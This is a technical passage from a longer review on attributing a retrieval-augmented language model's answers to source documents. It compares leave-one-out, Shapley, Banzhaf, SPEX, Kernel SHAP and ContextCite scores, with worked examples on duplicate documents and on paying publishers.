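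For some questions there is a good reason to prefer log-probability. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, in *Document Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use a question about the professions of two fictional characters, where each of two documents describes one character. Suppose the model gets each half of the answer with a probability of 0.9 if it has the right document and 0.1 if it doesn't, independently of the other half. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.81 with both documents, 0.09 with either and 0.01 with neither. The interaction is zero in log-probability, which fits the fact that each document affects only its own half of the answer. In probability it is 0.64, merely because the model has to get both halves right. (Nematov and colleagues call such documents complementary, and use "synergy" for chains like the one from D to E.)

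This argument doesn't apply to a one-word answer such as "Dundee", which has no separate halves. Log-probability is still convenient for such an answer because it puts the interaction in the same units as the leave-one-out scores.

Some conclusions about interaction hold on every scale that preserves the order of probabilities. If neither document alone makes the answer more likely than it is with no documents, but both together do, the interaction is positive on all these scales. It is negative on all of them when either of two duplicates raises the answer's probability as much as both together. Between these extremes, investigators who claim that two sources interact should name the scale they used and calculate the interaction on a second scale, which takes no extra runs.

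### Do the effects usually add up?

Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed random sets of sentences in the example about the weather in Antarctica, where two sentences accounted for most of the answer. The results fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two remained, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects. More generally, they found that a formula that adds up one number per source often predicted the model's behaviour well.

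However, they measured these effects in log-odds. Suppose the probability of an answer is 0.90 with two sources, 0.50 with either one and 0.10 with neither. Each removal divides the odds by nine, so the effects add up exactly in log-odds. In log-probability, each source has a leave-one-out score of 0.59, but removing both lowers the log-probability by 2.20, so the interaction is −1.02. Evidence that effects add up in log-odds therefore doesn't show that leave-one-out scores, which use log-probability, add up too.

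Liu and colleagues did use log-probability when they found a correlation of 0.97 between a paragraph's score and the summed scores of its sentences. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on all the paragraphs in their HotpotQA contexts, and the result is good evidence that an investigator can skip low-scoring paragraphs. But it only covers sentences within the same paragraph, and HotpotQA questions often require combining facts from different paragraphs, like those in D and E.

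A high correlation can also hide many failures. For example, 80 of 100 paragraphs might be irrelevant and score zero on both measures, while the other 20 each score 3.0 when removed whole. For 15 of those 20, the sentence scores also sum to 3.0, but for the other five they sum to 4.5 because two sentences depend on each other. The correlation is still 0.98, although the sum is 50% too high for a quarter of the relevant paragraphs. The irrelevant paragraphs produce much of the agreement, and HotpotQA contexts contain many of them by design.

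Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, provide evidence that points the other way. They hid random sets of sentences in 100 HotpotQA contexts and recorded how likely Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was to give its original answer, using the average log-probability per token. They then fitted several formulas to the results and tested each on 10,000 new random combinations per question. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average:

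| Sentences in the context | One number per sentence | Pairs added | Pairs and triples added | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 16–31 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 | | 0.57 |
| 64–127 | 0.53 | | | 0.63 |

Cells are blank where listing every combination took too much computation. SPEX, the researchers' own method, looks for the important combinations without listing every possible one.

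In the shortest contexts, a formula that adds up the effects of single sentences explains only 38% of the variation, and adding terms for pairs of sentences raises this to 63%. So for questions that require several facts, adding up separate effects can be a poor approximation. The results are weaker evidence about leave-one-out removal, because it removes one sentence at a time while random hiding removes about half of them. Kang and colleagues also replaced the hidden sentences with a token for unknown words, which can have effects of its own, and they tested only one small model. Some of the interactions might disappear if effects were measured in log-odds.

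### Testing pairs

Removing every pair of sources, as in the search for duplicates, also reveals complementary ones. For each pair,

interaction = first leave-one-out score + second leave-one-out score − joint removal score

Removing every pair of sentences from a 41-sentence context takes 862 runs, including the full context and the single removals. This measures the interaction between two sources when all the others are present, so it would show no interaction between D and E if F were in the context.

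Complementary sources are easier to find than duplicates because they have high leave-one-out scores. An investigator can calculate those scores first and then test only the pairs among the top few sources. Five high-scoring sentences form ten pairs, so the procedure takes 52 runs instead of 862. If an answer depends on a chain of three facts, all three pairs will show a positive interaction, and removing all three facts together measures their combined effect. The shortcut fails when the context repeats each fact, since none of those sentences will have a high score.

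### Shapley interaction indices

The interaction between D and E was zero with F in the context and 1.39 without it. A Shapley interaction index reduces such results to one number by averaging over every possible set S of other sources. With n sources in total, the interaction given S has the weight

|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!

where |S| is the number of sources in S. These weights give every size of S the same total influence. For D and E there are two possible sets, the empty one and the one containing only F. Each has a weight of one half, so the index is 0.69. The Banzhaf interaction index gives every set the same weight instead, which makes no difference with three documents but does with four or more.

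The average is useful for ranking pairs in a long context, but it can differ from every value it summarizes. D and E interact strongly or not at all, depending on F, and an average of 0.69 matches neither case. With only a few documents, the separate values are more informative.

Two variants, the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap, score each source and every combination up to a chosen size, and these scores add up to the effect of the whole context. When D and E are the only documents and the chosen size is two, both variants give the same scores as earlier, 0.69 for D, 0.69 for E and 1.39 for the pair.

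Calculating any of these indices exactly requires running the model once for every subset of the sentences, and 41 sentences have more than two trillion subsets. Approximate methods need fewer runs, but they still list every combination up to the chosen size, and Kang and colleagues say these methods are practical only up to about 20 inputs. In their tests on HotpotQA, the method for estimating the Shapley-Taylor index did not finish within thirty minutes.

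### Searching for a few large interactions

SPEX avoids the long list by assuming that only a few combinations matter. It represents v(S) as a sum of terms, one for each possible combination of sources, and searches for the few large ones. The coefficients of these terms come from a Fourier transform. For a context with two documents, the pair's coefficient is a quarter of their interaction.

The search has five steps:

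1. Choose which sets of sources to hide, following patterns from error-correcting codes, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals.
2. Run the model on each altered context and record the score of the original answer.
3. Transform the results into a smaller set of totals, each of which adds up the coefficients of many combinations. If few coefficients are large, most totals contain at most one of them.
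4. Identify the combination behind each large coefficient. Shifting the hiding pattern flips the coefficient's sign in a way that depends on the sources involved, so the sequence of signs works like a coded message that spells out their names.
5. Subtract the coefficients already found from the totals and repeat the search until it finds no more.

On HotpotQA, the combinations that SPEX ranked highest matched the sentences human annotators marked better than those from two Shapley and Banzhaf methods. In one context of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences the annotators had marked. This is encouraging, but the model may not have used the sentences that annotators marked.

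Kang and colleagues also gave a model a picture that it described as "A dog playing with a basketball". They found a positive interaction between the parts showing the dog and the ball, meaning that the description was more likely with both parts visible than their separate effects would predict. They suggest that the model understood how the two were related, but an interaction does not show how a model combined its sources.

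The main drawback of SPEX is its cost. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce it by making a further assumption, which is that large interactions are usually hierarchical. If three sources matter as a group, then smaller groups among them tend to matter too. Their method works as follows:

1. Hide random sets of sources and record the model's score for each.
2. Train a set of decision trees to predict the score from which sources are present. The trees are built one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.
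3. Calculate the coefficients directly from the trees, which takes no further runs of the language model, and keep the largest.
4. If it improves the predictions, re-estimate the remaining coefficients from the recorded scores.

The number of runs SPEX needs depends on a parameter that controls how thoroughly it searches. Kang and colleagues used the highest of the three settings below for their main results. ProxySPEX was tested with between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n runs.

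| Method | 14 sources | 41 sources | 100 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every subset | 16,384 | 2.2 trillion | about 10³⁰ |
| Every pair, removed from the full context | 106 | 862 | 5,051 |
| SPEX, lowest setting | 1,344 | 1,728 | 1,968 |
| SPEX, middle setting | 5,376 | 6,912 | 7,872 |
| SPEX, highest setting | 21,504 | 27,648 | 31,488 |
| ProxySPEX | 107–426 | 439–1,757 | 1,329–5,315 |

Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for equally accurate predictions, but that figure comes from film reviews and image captions. They also tested it on 50 HotpotQA questions with 64 to 128 sentences each. With 8 n log₂ n runs, where n is the number of sentences, removing the sets of sentences ProxySPEX found changed the model's output more than removing those found by a regression that gives each sentence one number. With the same number of runs, SPEX did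 not beat the regression.

The evidence that interactions are hierarchical also comes from film reviews and image captions, and the trees did badly in simulations with non-hierarchical interactions. This weakness is probably a minor problem for chains like the one from D to E. A single document's coefficient reflects contexts both with and without its partner, so it can be large even if the document is useless alone. In the first version of the example, the coefficients for D and E are each 0.69 in magnitude and the coefficient for the pair is 0.35, which is the kind of pattern the trees are designed to find.

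These shortcuts are often unnecessary when the sources are whole documents. Five retrieved documents have 32 subsets and ten have 1,024, so an investigator can run the model on every subset and calculate every interaction exactly, on any scale and for any choice of S.

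## How does the Shapley value divide credit among documents?

The Shapley value reduces the values of all the subsets of documents to one score per document. If the documents are added to an empty context one at a time, each one can raise or lower v. A document's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Here the members are the documents, and the earnings are the rise in the log-probability of the answer.

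Documents A and A2 both state that the Alder Bridge opened in 1931. In the invented figures used earlier, A raises the log-probability of "1931" by 2.28 if it is added first, but by only 0.02 if A2 is already there. The two orders are equally likely, so A's Shapley value is the average, 1.15. A2 has the same value, and the two values add up to 2.30, the full drop in log-probability when both documents are removed.

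For n documents, the Shapley value of document i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other documents. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the documents in S enter before i. Those documents can enter in |S|! different orders, and the ones after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders.

If document i enters last, S contains all the other documents, and the second bracket is the leave-one-out score. Each document comes last in 1/n of the orders, so with ten documents the leave-one-out score has a weight of one tenth in the average. The sufficiency score, which comes from adding the document to an empty context, has the same weight. With only two documents, the Shapley value is the midpoint of these two scores. Documents D and E, which the model needed together to answer "Dundee", each have a sufficiency score of 0.69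 and a leave-one-out score of 2.08, so each has a Shapley value of 1.39. Each document gets its separate effect plus half of the interaction, and the two values add up to 2.77, the effect of both documents together.

### The four axioms

Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, state the properties that define the Shapley value for sources in a search system:

- Efficiency: the scores of all the documents add up to v(all documents) − v(∅).
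- Symmetry: two documents have the same score if adding either one to any set without them has the same effect.
- Null player: a document has a score of zero if adding it never changes the value of any set.
- Additivity: if an investigator adds two measures of value together, each document's score on the combined measure is the sum of its scores on the two.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four.

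Additivity is useful for long answers. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a document's Shapley value for the whole answer is the sum of its values for each token. Randl and colleagues sum token scores in this way.

The additivity axiom concerns adding two measures of value, not two documents, and the Shapley value satisfies it for any v. The name has caused some confusion. In *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) say that documents generally violate the axioms because log-likelihood is "non-additive", meaning that documents can interact. But if the effects of documents always added up, every document's leave-one-out score would equal its Shapley value, and there would be no reason to calculate the Shapley value.

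Leave-one-out scores satisfy every axiom except efficiency. The null-player axiom requires irrelevant documents to score zero, but relevant documents can score zero too. Two identical documents can both score zero without breaking symmetry, additivity or the null-player axiom. Efficiency rules this out because the credit for the fact they share has to go to some document. Even a Shapley value of zero doesn't prove that a document is irrelevant, because the document may make the answer more likely in some contexts and less likely in others.

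### A game with three documents

Suppose someone asks in which years the Alder Bridge opened and got a new deck. A and its copy A2 both give 1931 as the opening year. Document B, the newspaper report on the deck, gives 1987 for the new deck. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the value be 1 if the context contains both years and 0 otherwise. The answer then needs B and either A or A2. The three documents can enter in six orders:

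| Order of entry | Document that completes the answer |
|---|---|
| A, A2, B | B |
| A, B, A2 | B |
| A2, A, B | B |
| A2, B, A | B |
| B, A, A2 | A |
| B, A2, A | A2 |

B completes the answer in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. A and A2 each complete it in one order, so each has a value of 1/6.

The Banzhaf value averages the same contributions over subsets instead of orders, and counts every subset equally:

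Banzhaf value of i = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)]

It is a common measure of voting power, as Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) note in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*. For each document in the example, the other two form four subsets. B completes the answer when it joins A, A2 or both, but not when it enters an empty context, so its Banzhaf value is 3/4. A completes the answer only when it joins B alone, so its value is 1/4. The scores compare as follows:

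| Score | B | A | A2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three kinds of score rank B first, but leave-one-out gives A and A2 the same score as irrelevant documents. Its scores add up to 1 here only by coincidence. If the question asked only for the opening year, leave-one-out would give all three documents a score of zero.

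The Banzhaf values add up to more than 1 because the Banzhaf value doesn't satisfy efficiency. Instead, merging two documents produces one whose value is the sum of their original values. Merging A and A2, for example, gives a document with a value of 1/2.

### Any number of copies

Suppose the question asks only for the opening year, and m documents contain it. The value is 1 if the context includes at least one of these documents, so each one adds to the value only when none of the others is present.

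Each of the m copies is equally likely to come first in a random order, so its Shapley value is 1/m. The axioms give the same result, because symmetry makes the copies' scores equal and efficiency makes them add up to 1. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) uses this argument to share credit among a language model's attempts at a problem when several of them follow the same reasoning.

The Banzhaf value averages a copy's contribution over all 2ᵐ⁻¹ subsets of the other m − 1 copies. A copy contributes 1 to the empty subset and 0 to every other, so its Banzhaf value is 1/2ᵐ⁻¹. Its leave-one-out score is 1 when m = 1 and 0 when m ≥ 2.

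| Copies | Shapley, each | Banzhaf, each | Leave-one-out, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0 |

Five copies have a combined Shapley value of 1 and a combined Banzhaf value of 0.31. Adding irrelevant documents to the context changes neither value.

Real copies are rarely equally useful. In the earlier case where A2 was a badly scanned page, the leave-one-out scores are 0.41 for A and 0.02 for A2, while the Shapley values are 1.34 and 0.96. The Shapley values still show that A is the better source, but also that A2 could have supplied the year.

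### How well this handles redundancy

In *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) prefer the Shapley value to leave-one-out because leave-one-out scores documents at about zero when they share the same good content. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) claim in *Shapley Context Pruning* that the Shapley value "inherently resists" this failure.

The claim holds for two or three copies but weakens as copies accumulate. If the copies of the opening year share a total of 2.30 in log-probability, each of two copies gets 1.15 and each of four gets about 0.58, which is below 0.69, the threshold at which Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a source relevant. With fifty copies, each gets about 0.05. An investigator who knows which documents are copies can add their scores to recover the 2.30, but one who looks only at the top of the ranking may miss them all.

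Adding up the scores is not enough when the answer also needs another fact. In the question about both years, A and B each have a Shapley value of 1/2 if A2 is absent. Adding A2 lowers the combined value of the documents with the opening year to 1/3 and raises B's value to 2/3, even though B has not changed and the answer still needs both years equally.

More copies of the opening year raise B's value because one is more likely to be present when B enters. With m copies, B fails to complete the answer only when it enters before all of them, which happens in 1/(m + 1) of the orders. B's value is therefore m/(m + 1), and the copies split the remaining 1/(m + 1) equally. With five copies, B has 5/6 and each copy has 1/30. As the number of copies grows, the Shapley values approach the leave-one-out scores of 1 for B and 0 for each copy.

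The Banzhaf value does slightly better at first. Adding A2 leaves the combined value of the opening year at 1/2, although B still rises to 3/4. With five copies, however, the combined value falls to 0.16, slightly less than the Shapley total of 0.17.

Copying a document can also raise its publisher's total credit. Suppose the question asks only for the opening year, and document A and an unrelated document G both contain it. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If A's publisher posts the same page again, its two pages have a combined value of 2/3, and G's value falls to 1/3. Han and colleagues prove that copying never lowers the copier's total Shapley value when documents have diminishing returns, meaning that a document never adds more as the context grows. As the number of copies increases, their total value approaches what the document would be worth alone. In the question about both years,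 A is worth nothing alone, so the combined value of its copies falls towards zero.

A publisher's Banzhaf total doesn't change with the first extra copy of a document and never rises with later ones, so the publisher gains nothing by copying. Han and colleagues also propose a version of the Shapley value that resists copying by giving less weight to small contexts. It satisfies the other three axioms but not efficiency.

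### Whether dilution is a fault

This dilution of credit is defensible if the aim is to find which documents are hard to replace. The system can't answer the question about both years without B, but it can lose A without harm. Publishers would also have more reason to produce unique content if their payments depended on these scores.

Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, tested payment rules on answers to 1,974 search queries about the war between Iran and the United States. They broke news articles into single facts and comments and recorded which publishers had carried each one. On average, 22.4 publishers had carried each cited item. One rule has the same form as the game with three documents, because under it an answer with anything missing is worth nothing. Under this rule, 66.3% of the money went to publishers that were the only source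 of at least one cited item. The share was 97.1% when the researchers counted only the publishers retrieved for each query.

Mobius and colleagues do not recommend the rule. A publisher can lose most of its payment because one more outlet carries the same fact, or receive a large one because the system fails to match two differently worded sentences with the same meaning. The rule may also pay better for commentary than for original reporting, because it favours unique content and other outlets copy facts more often than opinions. Only 10.5% of the cited news facts had a single publisher, compared with 49.3% of the comments.

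Dilution can hide a document that the model relied on. If five documents give the opening year, document A's score falls to 1/30 because the other four repeat the year, even if the model copied it from A. A reader trying to trace the answer may then assume that A hardly mattered. Like the other removal scores, the Shapley value cannot show which copy the model used.

This objection is weaker for a single copy, because A's low score correctly shows that another document could have replaced it. Lowering the combined score of all the documents with the opening year is harder to justify, because the answer would still fail if all of them were removed.

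Grouping the copies before dividing the credit avoids this. Ye and Yoganarasimhan's Cluster Shapley method treats documents with similar content as a single player and splits the group's value evenly among them. They designed it mainly to save computation, but it would also keep the opening year's share constant. In the game with three documents, B would get 1/2 and each of the two copies 1/4. With five copies, B would still get 1/2 and each copy 1/10. As with joint removal, grouping works only if each group contains every copy and nothing else.

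Mobius and colleagues also consider adding documents in order of publication instead of averaging over all orders. If every fact is worth the same, the first publisher of a fact then receives all the credit for it. This may be a sensible way to pay for reporting if the recorded times are reliable, but it doesn't help explain an answer, because the model may have taken the year from a page that copied it.

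### Choosing a measure of value

The axioms determine how to divide a given value, but not how to measure it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that different ways of setting up the calculation give such different results that the uniqueness of the Shapley value is "meaningless". That goes a little far, since the axioms still rule out other divisions once an investigator has chosen a measure.

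In the question about both years, half an answer was worth nothing. If each year is worth 1/2 instead, B has a Shapley value of 1/2 and the two copies have 1/4 each. Adding more copies of the opening year doesn't change B's Shapley value. Mobius and colleagues describe both cases with one formula, in which learning a share x of the facts is worth x^α. When α = 1, each fact adds the same amount, and as α grows, the formula approaches the all-or-nothing case. When α = 2, B has a Shapley value of 7/12 and each copy has 5/24.

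Probability and log-probability differ in a similar way. Suppose the answer with both years has the same probabilities as the earlier answer about two fictional characters: 0.81 with both facts in the context, 0.09 with one and 0.01 with neither. The documents' shares of the total credit are:

| Measure of value | B | A | A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a complete answer, otherwise 0 | 67% | 17% | 17% |
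| Probability of the answer | 63% | 18% | 18% |
| Log-probability of the answer | 50% | 25% | 25% |

With log-probability, adding A2 doesn't reduce the credit for the opening year, because each year affects only its own part of the answer. This no longer holds when the model has to combine the two years. If someone asks how old the bridge was when it got its new deck, the model needs both years to work out the answer, 56 years. Log-probability then behaves much like the all-or-nothing measure, and B again gets about two thirds of the credit.

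Another option is to let the model write a new answer for each subset and have a second model grade it. Patel and colleagues tried this and found that two answers with the same meaning received average grades of 0.3 and 1.0. A document can gain or lose credit from such differences even if it didn't change the answer's meaning. The grades also measure the quality of the new answers, whereas the log-probability of the original answer shows what made that answer likely. Log-probability is therefore better for explaining an answer the model has already given.

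### The empty context as a baseline

Shapley values divide the difference between a model's output and a baseline, as *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) explains for models in general. For documents, the baseline is usually v(∅), the log-probability of the answer when the model sees only the question. The documents share little credit if the model already gives the answer a high probability without them, and they may share too much if v(∅) is unusually low.

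Suppose the prompt tells the model to answer only from the documents. With no documents, the model will probably refuse, so "1931" might have a probability of just 0.001. The walking guide, document C, doesn't contain the year, but with C in the context the model stops refusing and guesses, and the probability of "1931" rises to 0.09. With A alone it is 0.88, and with both A and C it is 0.90. The scores (again from invented figures) are:

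| Document | Leave-one-out | Shapley, empty baseline | Shapley, baseline with an unrelated page |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.30 | 4.54 | 2.29 |
| C | 0.02 | 2.26 | 0.01 |

Document C has a Shapley value of 2.26 although it contains nothing about the opening year. This credit comes from cases where C is the first document added to an empty prompt. Leave-one-out avoids the error because it never tests an empty context. An investigator can correct the Shapley value by keeping an unrelated page in every prompt, or by dropping the instruction to answer only from the documents.

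Other baselines can also introduce errors. One approach, common for models that use tabular data, fills each gap with values that are likely given the remaining data. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a model that predicts mortality without using body mass index. This approach still gave body mass index a high score because it is correlated with measurements the model does use, such as arm circumference. Similarly, replacing a missing document with a page that a search would probably find could put the opening year back into the prompt, so deleting the document is safer in this respect.

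### The order of the documents in the prompt

The Shapley formula averages over the orders in which documents could enter, but it uses only one value for each set. A language model reads the documents in a particular order, and its answer may depend on that order. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by training a separate small network that ignores order and using it to value sets of sentences, but the scores then describe that network, not the model that wrote the answer.

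If the investigator keeps the documents in their original order, two identical copies can have different Shapley values because one comes before B and the other after it. This doesn't violate symmetry, since the two copies affect the model differently. Patel and colleagues found that order affected their method, in which a language model rates how well each source supports the answer. On 30 questions with two relevant sources each, the method's agreement with human labels was 0.12 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the relevant sources came first than when the order was random.

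Shuffling the documents before every run and averaging the results reduces these differences, but it changes what the scores measure. Shuffling is more suitable for judging what a document contributes wherever it appears in the prompt. To find out why the model gave one particular answer, it is better to keep the original order.

### Contexts the model would never see in use

A system that always retrieves ten documents never has to answer with one document or none, yet these small contexts strongly affect the Shapley value. Han and colleagues show that it gives equal weight to every possible number of other documents, whereas the Banzhaf value concentrates on medium-sized sets. With ten documents in total, the weights are:

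| Other documents present | Shapley | Banzhaf | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 1–3 | 30% | 25.2% | 0% |
| 4–5 | 20% | 49.2% | 0% |
| 6–8 | 30% | 25.2% | 0% |
| 9 | 10% | 0.2% | 100% |

The Shapley value can credit a document for an effect that occurs only in small contexts, never in normal use. For example, if the model uses a fact in a short prompt but not in a long one, the document with that fact has a positive Shapley value, even though deleting it from the full context changes nothing.

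Giving less weight to small contexts would reduce this problem, but it would also make copies harder to detect. If five of the ten documents give the opening year, each of them adds something only when the other four are absent, which limits the context to at most five other documents. Leaving out these smaller contexts would give all five copies a score of zero, as leave-one-out does.

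## Can document Shapley values be estimated at an affordable cost, and do they do better?

A Shapley value depends on v for every set of documents, and n documents form 2ⁿ sets. Exact values therefore take 32 runs of the model for five documents, 1,024 for ten and about a million for twenty, while leave-one-out scores take 6, 11 and 21. If the model's probabilities are available, each run is a single forward pass, usually over a shortened prompt, so computing exact values is practical for five documents and often for ten. The same runs can score every statement in a long answer.

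The cost is much higher if the value of a set of documents is the quality of a new answer written from it. Ye and Yoganarasimhan valued eight Amazon reviews for each question. They had GPT-4o write a summary from each of the 255 non-empty subsets of these reviews and grade every summary four times, which cost about $1.30 per question. At that price, a search engine that answers 400 million questions a month would pay $520 million monthly.

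With twenty documents, or with sentences as sources, an investigator has to estimate the values from a sample of the sets.

### Sampling orders

The simplest estimate follows the definition of the Shapley value as an average over orders:

1. Put the documents in a random order.
2. Start with an empty context and add the documents one at a time in that order, recording v after each addition.
3. Credit each document with the change in v when it entered.
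4. Repeat with new random orders and average each document's credits.

The random order only determines which sets to test. Within the prompt, the documents can stay in their original order.

With ten documents, each order passes through eleven sets, but all orders share the empty and full sets. So k orders take at most 2 + 9k runs, and 100 runs are enough for ten orders. The credits from each order add up to the effect of the whole context, so their averages do too, however many orders are used.

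Estimates from only a few orders are rough, especially for copies. Suppose the question asks when the Alder Bridge opened, and five of the ten documents contain the year. In each order, the first of these copies to enter gets all the credit. After three orders, at least two of the five copies still have an estimate of zero, although each copy's true value is 1/5. Even after ten orders, each copy has an 11% chance of an estimate of zero. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes about four times as many runs.

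Patel and colleagues tested a refinement that pairs each order with its reverse. With two documents, this covers both possible orders, so the result is exact. With more documents, the result is still exact if they interact only in pairs, but five copies interact in larger groups.

Another refinement, truncated sampling, stops adding documents once v is close to its value for the full context, and gives the remaining documents zero credit. This saves runs when a few documents determine the answer, but it can miss a document that would have made the answer less likely.

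### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, estimates Shapley values by regression. It looks for one number per document, such that adding up the numbers for the documents in a set predicts v for that set:

1. Choose some sets of documents and run the model on each.
2. Give each set of s documents the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size.
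3. Find the numbers that minimise the weighted squared error of the predictions, while keeping the predictions exact for the empty and full contexts.
4. Use these numbers as the scores.

If the investigator runs the model on every set of documents, the scores are the exact Shapley values. With ten documents, a set of one or nine documents has 70 times the weight of a set of five, so a sample should contain mostly very small and very large sets.

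For ten documents, testing every set of one document and every set of nine, plus the empty and full contexts, takes 22 runs. The sufficiency and leave-one-out scores use the same runs. Solving the regression for these sets alone estimates each document's value as the average of its two scores plus a correction, which is the same for every document and makes the estimates add up to the effect of the whole context.

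In the earlier game with three documents, the answer needed B and either A or A2. B's midpoint is 1/2, and the midpoints of A and A2 are both 0. These add up to 1/2, but the full answer is worth 1, so the correction adds 1/6 to each document's score. B then scores 2/3, and A and A2 score 1/6 each. These are the exact Shapley values, because with three documents the method uses every possible set.

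With ten documents, the 22 runs give only an approximation. If five documents contain the opening year, each of them gets 0.35 and each irrelevant document gets −0.15, but the true values are 0.20 and 0. The ranking is correct but the amounts are wrong, and this error matters more for paying publishers than for explaining an answer.

### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang and colleagues call their regression method ContextCite. It also fits one number per source, but it gives every set the same weight:

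1. Keep or remove each source at random, with a probability of 1/2.
2. Run the model on what remains and record the probability p of the original answer, or of one statement in it.
3. Convert p to log-odds, which can take any value and so suit a linear formula better than probabilities do.
4. Repeat for the chosen number of runs, which ranged from 32 to 256 in the main experiments.
5. Fit the numbers with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the sum of their absolute sizes, and use them as the scores.

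The penalty sets many of the numbers to exactly zero, which suits a context where only a few sentences matter and lets the method use fewer runs than there are sources. In the example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences. In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sources, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources.

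Without the penalty, and with enough runs, ContextCite would estimate a Banzhaf value. Each source is present in half of the sets, independently of the others, so a source's coefficient is the average log-odds with the source minus the average without it. Every set S that lacks the source has a partner that differs only by including it. The difference between the averages is therefore

(1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [g(S with i) − g(S)]

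where g is the log-odds of the answer and the sum runs over all sets S of the other sources. This is the Banzhaf formula with log-odds as the measure of value. Kernel SHAP's weights make the same kind of fit produce Shapley values instead.

The Banzhaf value of each copy roughly halves with every additional copy, and the penalty then removes small values altogether. Suppose the probability of "1931" is 0.90 with any number of copies and 0.09 with none, a difference of 4.51 in log-odds. Suppose also that the penalty reduces each coefficient by 0.05. (All these figures are invented.)

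| Copies | Coefficient of each copy | After the penalty | Random sets without any copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.51 | 4.46 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 2.26 | 2.21 | 1 in 4 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 1 in 32 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 in 1,024 |

With ten copies, every copy scores zero, and the result looks the same as if the model had answered from parametric knowledge. Removing the penalty would help little, because 32 random sets have only a 3% chance of including a set that contains no copies.

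Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that a linear formula may fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest holding out a few random removals and checking whether the scores predict their effects. This check is useful when there are two or three copies of the information. With ten, the held-out removals will also almost always leave at least one copy in place, so the check can't measure the effect of removing all ten.

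In 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with leave-one-out on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, using Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. One test removed the top one, three or five sentences and measured the fall in log-probability. A second checked how well the scores ranked the effects of random removals. Except on single-sentence removals, where no method can do better than leave-one-out, ContextCite generally matched or outperformed it with only 32 runs. The second test somewhat favours ContextCite, because it draws its random sets the same way ContextCite does.

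Whether ContextCite needs fewer runs than leave-one-out depends on the number of sources. Articles in TyDi QA, a set of questions about Wikipedia pages, averaged 166 sentences, so leave-one-out took about five times as many runs as ContextCite. News articles averaged 32 sentences, and the two methods took about the same number of runs. With ten documents as sources, leave-one-out takes a third as many runs as ContextCite.

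ContextCite also found more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP, particularly with few runs. This may be because the contexts were long. With 98 sentences, 32 sets that each contain or omit only one sentence leave most sentences untested, whereas 32 random halves include each sentence about 16 times and omit it about 16 times. ContextCite's advantage should be smaller with ten documents.

### A comparison on ten documents

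Nematov and colleagues compared these methods with exact Shapley values on 100 questions from Natural Questions, which contains Google searches, and 100 from BioASQ, which contains biomedical questions. Each question had ten documents: five that could help answer it, four on the same topic that could not, and one that was irrelevant. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3B, and measured the value of each set of documents as the log-probability of the model's original response. Computing exact Shapley values required all 1,024 possible sets per question, while the sampling methods were limited to 32, 64 or 100.

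Kernel SHAP came closest to the exact values, with ContextCite just behind. With 100 sets, both had correlations above 0.95 with the exact values. For both, Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of documents, was above 0.7 on BioASQ and above 0.6 on Natural Questions. A tau of 0.6 means that about 80% of pairs are in the same order, if there are no ties. Truncated sampling of orders did less well. Leave-one-out came near the bottom, along with Beta Shapley, which changes how often sets of each size are sampled.

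The researchers then tested whether the scores could find the documents that mattered most together. For each question, they removed every possible group of two, three, four and five documents to find the group of each size with the largest effect. They measured what share of that group appeared among a method's top-scoring documents. The table shows averages over the three models and four group sizes:

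| Method | Sets per question | Natural Questions | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Truncated sampling of orders | 32 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| ContextCite | 32 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Kernel SHAP | 32 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
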